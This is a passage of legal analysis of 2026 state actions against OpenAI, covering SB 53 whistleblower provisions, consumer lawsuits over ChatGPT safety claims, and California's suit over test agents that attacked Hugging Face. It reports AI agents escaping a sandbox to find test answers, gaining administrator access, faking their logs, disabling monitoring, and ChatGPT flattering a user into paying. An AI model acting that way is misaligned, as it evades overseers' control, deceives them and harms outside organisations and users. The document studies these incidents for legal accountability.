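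SB 53 bars developers from using confidentiality agreements to prevent protected reports to California's AG. Such agreements can still restrict what employees tell journalists, customers or the victims of an incident. SB 53 would probably not have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the agents that took over a German wiki. It is also unclear whether the law would have protected someone who warned Services Australia about the Medicare breach before OpenAI did, because it names the AG and federal authorities but not foreign governments.

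Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and normally share reports with directors and officers quarterly. This could generate valuable evidence, because an executive who received a warning in March would find it hard to say in September that nobody had raised the problem.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek a quick court order and recover legal fees. If a dismissed employee, for example, shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. State fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers too low to deter a large developer.

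Employees can report through the AG's hotline, but the law does not guarantee that they can do so anonymously. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to LegiScan. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the AG to tell the Legislature and the governor about the reports it has reviewed, without compromising employees' confidentiality or developers' trade secrets.

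### Technical staff and trade secrets

An AG who obtains a developer's logs still needs someone who can interpret them. The 15 AGs' letter cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent. An investigator would have to work out which of those actions the model chose, which ones OpenAI's software triggered, and what any monitor should have detected.

The instructions in Alabama's subpoena suit emails better than agent logs. The subpoena requires most documents as page images on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive. It requires spreadsheets and databases in working form, which is much more useful for agent logs. Investigators may also need access to the model and the test environment, because a log records what happened in one run but not how often it would happen again.

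California is trying to build this expertise. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters, in an interview republished by The Standard, that his office was "beefing up" its staff through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". A 2025 bill, SB 69, would have made such a programme compulsory. According to LegiScan's *CA SB69*, it would have required the office to have a dedicated team and to recruit or train legal and technical staff with AI knowledge. Two Assembly committees approved the bill with no votes against, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), but the Appropriations Committee held it back on 29 August 2025.

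Bonta could build the programme without that law, but a later AG could also close it. Its size also matters, and the interview doesn't give its budget or number of technical staff. Other states can hire outside experts or rely on a larger office in a multistate investigation. Neither fully replaces permanent staff, who could read each new system card and notice claims that looked wrong before anyone complained.

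Developers are likely to object that test methods, model designs and security records are trade secrets. Trade secrecy usually justifies restricting who sees the evidence, but not withholding it. Alabama's affidavit allows OpenAI to withhold material only on the basis of a legal privilege. Before a lawsuit, the company and the AG can sign a confidentiality agreement. During a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that allows only named lawyers and experts to see the evidence. The experts might have to examine the most sensitive material on a computer at the developer's office, without taking a copy.

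A protective order directly addresses a company's main fear about handing over a trade secret, which is that competitors will learn it. In First Choice, the Court held that a promise of confidentiality did not cure the harm to the group, but that case involved donors, who may fear the state itself knowing their names.

A protective order does less to prevent leaks. Logs from a hacking test may contain working instructions for breaking into unpatched computers, and a multistate investigation could put copies in dozens of offices. The AGs could reduce that risk by keeping one secure copy and letting experts from each state examine it there. Protective orders also keep evidence from the public, sometimes permanently. Customers may never learn what an investigation found unless the AG files the evidence openly in court or requires its publication in a settlement, as the states did with the tobacco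 companies.

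## State lawsuits over chatbot safety claims

At least ten states sued OpenAI in 2026 over ChatGPT's safety and what the company told consumers and parents about it. Florida sued on 1 June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. None of these cases has gone to trial, so the states' accounts are still allegations.

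The states make two different arguments, that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT and that ChatGPT is a dangerous product.

### The statements Florida calls deceptive

The Florida Attorney General challenges marketing aimed at families, small businesses and people looking after their health.

| What OpenAI said or implied | Florida's main evidence against it | Fact or puffery? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Former staff said products came first | Puffery |
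| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Weak age checks and optional parental controls | Largely checkable |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on some data science tasks | Errors on other kinds of task | Checkable |
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Errors on many kinds of task | Mostly puffery |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm | Bad tax advice and invented court rulings | Depends on the task shown |
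| ChatGPT can help people manage their healthcare | Unreliable diagnoses, and a death after advice about drugs | Depends on what the post promised |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI cut one model's testing to a week | "Adequate" is an opinion, but specific tests are checkable |

Florida's evidence is often weakest for the statements that are easiest to test. An expert could check the data science claim by repeating the tests, but Florida's examples of errors come from news, law, tax and medicine, and ChatGPT could make all of those errors and still beat people at analysing data. Florida has much more striking evidence about OpenAI's mission. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A judge could believe Leike and still decide that "core to our mission" was too vague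 to be deceptive.

The claim about teenagers is probably Florida's best target. "Helps" allows for some failures, but "by default" suggests that the protections work without parents doing anything. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not verify users' ages, and that parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". OpenAI does have a system that predicts users' ages, so the state would want to know how often it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, and which protections that child then loses.

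Florida also has to match each statement to the version of ChatGPT that was available at the time. The complaint gives the date the state's lawyers viewed the post about teenagers, but not the date OpenAI published it. One of the complaint's main examples is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. Raine's conversations are strong evidence that ChatGPT was dangerous in early 2025, but weaker evidence that a later statement about new protections was false.

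Some of the evidence about teenagers concerns AI companions in general. It helps explain why teenagers are vulnerable to chatbots, but it can't show whether OpenAI's protections worked.

The medical evidence is more useful. In one study Florida cites, people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who did not. Two users described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study undermines any advertisement implying that ChatGPT makes self-diagnosis reliable, but it doesn't show that AI made people's diagnoses worse overall.

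Florida also argues that ChatGPT misleads people by using words like "I" and by imitating emotion. That argument would apply to almost every chatbot, and most adults know that ChatGPT is software. Florida's example of Allan Brooks is closer to an ordinary consumer case. According to the complaint, Brooks bought a subscription after ChatGPT convinced him that he was close to a mathematical breakthrough and told him he needed a paid plan to work on it. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. But Brooks is Canadian, so Florida would need similar examples from its own residents.

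### Safety testing and Altman's personal liability

Florida's allegation about safety testing mainly concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. OpenAI's preparedness team later said the process had been "squeezed".

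To prove deception, Florida needs a statement that the short evaluation made false. The clearest promise of testing that Florida describes is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was not a high-risk system under the framework, or that consumers never read the framework.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Leike's team but provided only 1% to 2%. The promise is specific and fairly easy to check, but Florida leaves it out of its list of deceptive statements. People choosing a chatbot probably wouldn't have known or cared about it.

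Nine of Florida's ten claims name Altman as well as OpenAI. Courts generally hold an executive personally liable for a company's deception only if the executive knew or should have known about it and either took part in it or could have stopped it. Florida alleges that Altman chose which features went into ChatGPT, rushed GPT-4o's release and benefited personally. He made the "Ph.D. level experts" claim himself, though it may be puffery.

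Much of the case against Altman is about his character. The complaint spends 31 paragraphs on his career, including a dispute over how many people used his first company's app. More relevantly, Florida alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. But misleading a board is different from misleading consumers, and courts restrict the use of past dishonesty as evidence that someone lied again. Florida took many of these details from a New Yorker article that relied partly on unnamed sources. Testimony from a safety employee whom Altman overruled would be much stronger evidence.

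### Separating deception from harmful design

Florida's ten claims require quite different evidence, although the state bases all of them on the same facts.

| Florida's claim | What the state mainly has to prove |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Fraud (against OpenAI only) | OpenAI knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, and people relied on it |
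| Unfair practices | ChatGPT caused serious harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighed its benefits |
| Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms were unreasonably one-sided |
| Children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without proper notice and parental consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence (two claims) | OpenAI was careless, or reckless, and this caused harm |
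| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than users would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and this caused harm |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave inadequate warnings of known dangers, and this caused harm |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed the health or safety of the community |

The fraud claim looks weaker than the deceptive-practices claim. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but fraud normally requires more than carelessness. The complaint also doesn't name a Florida parent who relied on OpenAI's assurances.

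For the design claim, Florida has to show that ChatGPT's design caused harm. The state suggests that OpenAI could have built a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and listened to its own scientists, but this is too general to help a court much. An expert could test a more specific proposal, such as verifying ages or ending conversations in which someone is planning to harm themselves.

The 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman how to operate his handgun and when the student union was busy. OpenAI could argue that he would have attacked anyway. That would be an important defence to the negligence and design claims, but not to the deception claim, because Florida doesn't have to connect OpenAI's marketing to an injury. The shooting adds little to the deception claim, though, since nothing suggests that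 the victims were relying on OpenAI's advertisements.

Florida's lawsuit blurs the distinction between a product's design and claims about its safety. It lists the same ten practices as both unfair and unconscionable, including designing a product that promotes self-harm "while falsely representing its safety". If a jury agreed without explaining further, it might be unclear whether OpenAI had to change ChatGPT or only what it said about ChatGPT.

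Florida wants court orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, failing to warn about them, or collecting young children's data without parental consent. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection statute. In September 2026 the state also asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development during the case, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The deception claim alone would hardly justify a halt, because OpenAI can correct a false advertisement without stopping work on the product.

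### The eight lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and shared counsel, and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general.

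The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Like Florida, they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. They also cite the escape of the company's AI agents, which was not yet public when Florida sued. Idaho warns in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

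Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the attorneys general sued separately so that they could try their cases before local juries. New Mexico had just won that way against Meta. Separate suits also mean that a loss in Idaho would not end Iowa's case and that OpenAI has to defend itself in eight courts at once. But the judges could issue conflicting orders about a product that is much the same in every state.

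Arizona announced its case in the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, but only three of its five claims allege deception:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings.
- It hid its use of flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent.
- It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

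The other two claims allege that OpenAI acted unfairly by releasing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and by offering unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Arizona therefore separates false statements from dangerous design more clearly than Florida does. App store ratings are a particularly good target because the stores publish their criteria. The hacking claim is harder to classify as deception, because poor security doesn't mislead anyone by itself and silence about an incident isn't always unlawful.

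Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, describes the eight states as also alleging a public nuisance, but Arizona's five claims all come from consumer-protection law. Other states added claims based on their own laws:

- Arkansas accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and of breaking a state law on children's and teenagers' privacy. It seeks fines of $10,000 for each violation, or twice that if the victim was older or disabled.
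- Iowa also seeks higher penalties for harm to older people, and alleges that OpenAI deliberately marketed ChatGPT to them.
- Montana relies partly on its consumer privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online for longer.

Stan reports that Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state would ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. A monitor could check whether a test environment is secure, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will act in line with human values, so a judge would struggle to decide when to lift the second ban.

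### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. "No system can be perfect," it added in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. The company says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian.

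AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the eight complaints may predate the August changes. The states doubt that the current version is much safer. The week before the states sued, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults for now. If the protections work, OpenAI will have a good argument against an order to redesign ChatGPT, but it could still owe penalties for earlier false statements.

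OpenAI also says that teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Neither figure gives much information about the teenagers most at risk. If 2% of them spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also use it for emotional support. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI even knows which of its users are teenagers.

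The argument that no system is perfect is more useful against the design claims than the deception claims. The law doesn't require a product to prevent every injury, so a company that took reasonable precautions has a defence even if those precautions sometimes failed. In a deception case, the court would compare the protections with what OpenAI had promised. The argument would not help OpenAI if it had told parents that a protection was on by default when it was off for many children.

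### Whether a warning corrects a promise of safety

Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. A warning in the app that ChatGPT can make mistakes would partly address this, because people would see it before relying on an answer. The warning could correct the impression left by a general boast about ChatGPT's usefulness, but it would do little to correct a promise about teenagers' safety, because a parent who reads about "mistakes" is likely to think of factual errors, such as a wrong date, rather than a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

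OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned more specifically that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes this to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger, but OpenAI could use it to argue that it hid nothing. The warning probably informed researchers but not parents, most of whom don't read such reports. It also concerned replies to unsafe requests, whereas Florida alleges that ChatGPT sometimes made harmful suggestions without being asked.

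Disclosing a limit on parental alerts is more likely to correct a broad promise. If OpenAI says on the same page as the promise that it sends alerts only in certain situations and only to linked accounts, parents can understand what they are getting. A link to a separate help article would be less convincing as a correction.

### Other chatbot makers

Attorneys general have warned other companies too. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) lists Chai AI, Nomi AI and Replika among the recipients of the August 2025 letter. A state might find it harder to bring a deception case against a small company that has published little about safety, and would have to rely more on unfairness. The state could still challenge a specific statement, such as the app's age rating in an app store.

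Makers of companion chatbots sell the feeling of a relationship, so the argument about human-like behaviour could work better against their products than against ChatGPT. The companies could answer that adults who choose an artificial companion know what they are buying. That defence is much weaker when the user is a child, such as the minor in the federal case against Character.AI.

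## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the company Hugging Face that July. The suit is mainly about OpenAI's experiments and what it told the public about how it ran them, whereas the other state cases against OpenAI mostly concern ChatGPT and what the company told its users. California's appears to be the first state lawsuit to focus on a developer's internal testing. Arizona had accused OpenAI in October of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting incidents, but that was one of five claims in a case about ChatGPT.

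### The intrusion and the investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them so that it could measure their full ability. Agents running on these models left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part.

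The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Some accounts describe a longer incident. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for lawmakers, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. That period includes the agents' activity elsewhere on the internet before they got into Hugging Face.

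Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

California did not sign the letter that 15 other attorneys general sent OpenAI in August. It announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued 47 days later, whereas New York investigated ExxonMobil for about three years before suing. Suing this quickly lets California seek court orders while OpenAI is still testing similar models, but the state had to write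 its complaint without most of the records it had requested.

The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants an order against unfair competition, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

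### OpenAI's assurances and California's allegations

In the introduction to its complaint, California summarises OpenAI's assurances in the state's own words, without quoting or dating them.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran its tests under strict control | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing |
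| It watched the tests constantly | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape for weeks, then learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to hold the models | Agents got out and attacked other organisations, and agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security was too weak |

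The original wording of OpenAI's assurances will matter a lot, since a claim of "robust" monitoring is much closer to puffery than a claim of constant monitoring. California also needs the date of each assurance, because one that was true of OpenAI's tests in 2024 may have been false by 2026.

The allegation about oversight looks like the state's strongest, since a company that was watching constantly should have noticed the attack before the victim did. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity earlier, in May. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack, according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

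However, "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, the company's monitoring was worse than it claimed, though it may have believed the claim. If they saw the signs and kept testing, the monitoring worked and the managers' decisions were at fault. The evidence from May partly supports the second possibility, which would help California prove that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public but would also let OpenAI argue that it was monitoring as it had said.

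The two sides will probably also dispute what counts as oversight. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to control the models' behavior. OpenAI could say that its monitoring software never stopped running, but readers may well take "constant oversight" to mean that a person is watching.

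The figure of over 80 losses of control is hard to interpret because the introduction to the complaint doesn't define a loss of control or give the number of tests. At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said the company was reviewing billions of agent actions, so 80 incidents could be a very low rate. A low rate would be a good defense if OpenAI had promised only that escapes were rare, but it is a poor defense of a claim of strict control, particularly if several of the incidents affected outsiders.

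When OpenAI learned of those incidents may matter more than how many there were. If OpenAI knew of 30 when it repeated an assurance, California could show that the company knew the assurance was doubtful. Incidents that OpenAI found only when it searched its old records would show that the assurance was wrong, but not that anyone knew it was.

Breaking an internal policy isn't deceptive by itself, but it becomes deceptive if OpenAI told the public that it followed the policy. Even if OpenAI never said that, the policy could show what its own experts thought was necessary for safety, which would help California argue that the testing was unfair.

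California also quotes OpenAI's more recent publications. The company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and it later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports are useful mainly as evidence that the danger has continued, which the state will need to show if it wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. They can't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them, because they came out after the attack.

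### The unfair competition claim

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) but not the False Advertising Law, which California used alongside the UCL against Johnson & Johnson. The state probably left it out because a description of internal research is much less like an advertisement than a leaflet packed with a medical device. Relying on the UCL alone avoids having to show that the description was advertising, but it limits the state to one penalty per misleading statement instead of two.

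The deception argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI made factual statements about how it ran its tests.
2. Those statements covered tests like this one, in which it had removed the usual safeguards.
3. The statements were false or left a false impression.
4. They were likely to deceive members of the public about something that mattered to them.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker sandboxes its models. The pelvic mesh case left open whether California must prove materiality when seeking penalties, so OpenAI has good reason to argue the point. The state's best answer is that a company that lets an OpenAI agent into its computer systems would want to know whether OpenAI notices when its own agents misbehave.

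California can also argue that the testing was unfair, regardless of what OpenAI said about it. The state would argue that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate protection, causing substantial harm that the victims could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits did not justify. California courts use more than one test of unfairness, but they often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness.

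The weakest premise here is substantial harm. Hugging Face had to stop an attack and repair its systems, but there are no public reports of injuries or huge losses. Lindsay said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents took OpenAI customers' data or gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers. The California Attorney General instead emphasises the cost of protection, arguing in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That cost is real, but it would be hard to separate from what organisations already spend on protection against human hackers.

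OpenAI can point to real benefits of testing, because developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. Lindsay told lawmakers that the lesson of the attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". California could agree, since it objects to the conditions of the tests rather than to testing itself.

The parties would then have to argue about what safer testing would have cost. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security since the attack had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". So better protection was possible but expensive. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault. California would therefore do better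 to find out whether OpenAI's staff had proposed the same measures before July and what answer they got.

The weakest premise in a claim under the UCL's remaining ground, an "unlawful" practice, is that OpenAI broke some other law. Laws against hacking generally require someone to break into a computer knowingly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably be a federal crime if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. California could instead argue that the unlawful practice was creating a public nuisance or breaking SB 53.

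### The public nuisance claim

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The caption cites section 3494, which lets public officials have a public nuisance abated, meaning stopped and repaired.

This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, but California has to establish several other things.

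| Premise | California's support | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI caused the interference | It built the agents and ran the tests | The agents went beyond their task |
| It knew about the danger | It had warned of AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade | It believed the sandbox would hold |
| The interference was unreasonable | OpenAI could have tested the models more safely | The tests help defenders, and other developers run them too |
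| It affected a considerable number of people | Any computer connected to the internet could be next | The agents attacked a limited number of organisations |
| It is continuing | OpenAI and others found similar attacks after July | It has rebuilt its test environment |

California's case is unusually strong on the first premise. In 2017 the California Court of Appeal upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Those companies could point out that other people had bought the paint and put it on the walls, but there was no customer between OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI can say that it never told the agents to leave the test environment, but California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a place with known weaknesses. If the state can prove those weaknesses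 were known, the agents' independence will be a weak defence.

The weakest premise in the state's case against OpenAI is that the nuisance affects a considerable number of people. A break-in at one company is normally a wrong against that company. Lead paint was already in a very large number of homes when the California courts ruled on it, but this case depends partly on computers that nobody has attacked yet. The complaint mentions other targets, including databases of software code, informational websites and foreign government databases, the last apparently a reference to Australia's Medicare portal. A judge could still see these as separate intrusions, some of them outside California.

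The state could reasonably answer that many developers use Hugging Face, so an attack there can affect far more people than an attack on an ordinary business. It could also answer that a court can sometimes stop a nuisance before it does widespread damage, although the court will usually want evidence that the damage is likely, not just possible. The 80 losses of control could supply that evidence if enough of them involved outside systems, but they would help much less if most ended inside OpenAI's own network.

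Some courts have been reluctant to extend public nuisance to new kinds of harm. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI may well cite that decision, but it doesn't bind California's courts, and California isn't suing over a product OpenAI sold. A poorly contained experiment is closer to the older nuisance cases, in which something dangerous escaped from the defendant's land.

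OpenAI may also argue that it has nothing left to abate. Lindsay said in August that the company had stopped the relevant tests, "completely redesigned" the test environment and would restart work only when it was comfortable with the security. That would be a good defence if an outside expert confirmed it. But OpenAI's October report that agents could disable its monitoring gives a judge some reason not to rely on the company's word.

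### Whether OpenAI concealed incidents

California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI allegedly responded to the state's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

Part of the state's case is a dispute over evidence. OpenAI disclosed that there had been other incidents, telling the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but the state says it withheld the details. Without them, the state can't tell how many incidents harmed outsiders, when OpenAI found out, or whether it had told the public something different in the meantime.

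A poor response to a subpoena is not in itself a deceptive business practice, and California can now seek the same records through the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that it could not review so much material in less than seven weeks. That argument would be convincing if OpenAI had offered a timetable for producing the rest, but much less so if it had refused outright. The letters between the two sides should show which it did.

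OpenAI has a fairly good defence against any claim that it concealed the Hugging Face attack itself from the public. It identified its own models as responsible within eight days of the attack ending. A spokesperson quoted by Smalley says the company has also published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing more incidents.

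These reports don't establish what happened in the other incidents, or everything that happened in this one. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the independent report in late August. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Lindsay told lawmakers that OpenAI was "not here to mark our own homework", but the outside researchers did not assess what OpenAI's staff knew and what they did about it, which matters most to California.

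To prove a half-truth, California would need a statement that made OpenAI's account seem complete. Ethicon's problem was that it called a partial list of risks "a complete description". If OpenAI said it had disclosed every serious incident while knowing of others, the state would have a strong claim. If it said it was still investigating and would publish more, as Lindsay did in August, leaving out incidents would be harder to call deceptive. OpenAI would still have had to avoid specific false statements during the investigation.

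OpenAI's other main answer is that California has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. There is good evidence that OpenAI is not the only lab with the problem. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. Guru said the models had not broken out of a sandbox, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Snow said Meta's systems had also been involved in an incident.

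That answer is not a defence to the deception claim, because OpenAI is responsible for its own statements whatever happened at Anthropic. It is more relevant to the unfairness and nuisance claims, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions will want to know what other developers did. But common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, since a whole industry can be careless. The comparison could also hurt OpenAI if its competitors have better controls. Anthropic's three cases and OpenAI's 80 don't show whose controls are better, because the companies may have counted different things and run very different numbers of tests.

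### Whether SB 53 required a report

The intrusion clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Does the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No, because there were no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | No, because the known harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
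| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Most public discussion has overlooked the fourth kind of incident. The State Assembly's background paper mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED describes the law similarly. But according to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

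KQED also reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, it applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply unless OpenAI was also testing whether the agents would falsify their logs.

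California would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. The state could answer that agents able to hide their actions while attacking another company might do enormous damage if they had a different goal. Both arguments are reasonable, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large the increase in risk has to be.

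The Office of Emergency Services says the law did not require a report. Snow told the hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings, so the office may not have known about the faked logs. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category.

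No public evidence shows that OpenAI filed an SB 53 report anyway. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports, Snow replied that it was working and sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say that either had filed one. He described the companies' disclosures as voluntary. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

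A duty to report might not have changed much in this case, because OpenAI announced the attack publicly well within SB 53's 15-day limit. A duty to report all the other losses of control could have mattered more, because the state would not have had to investigate to learn how many there were.

### Why the caption doesn't cite SB 53

The state's own emergency office had already said that the attack was not reportable, so a claim that OpenAI broke the law by failing to report it would have started badly. But California could also have sued under SB 53's duty to follow a published framework or its ban on misleading statements. There are several likely reasons why it did not put SB 53 in the caption:

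- California alleges that OpenAI broke its "internal policies", which may not be part of its published framework. The framework must cover risks from models that get around oversight inside the company, but the state would have to identify a specific commitment that OpenAI broke.
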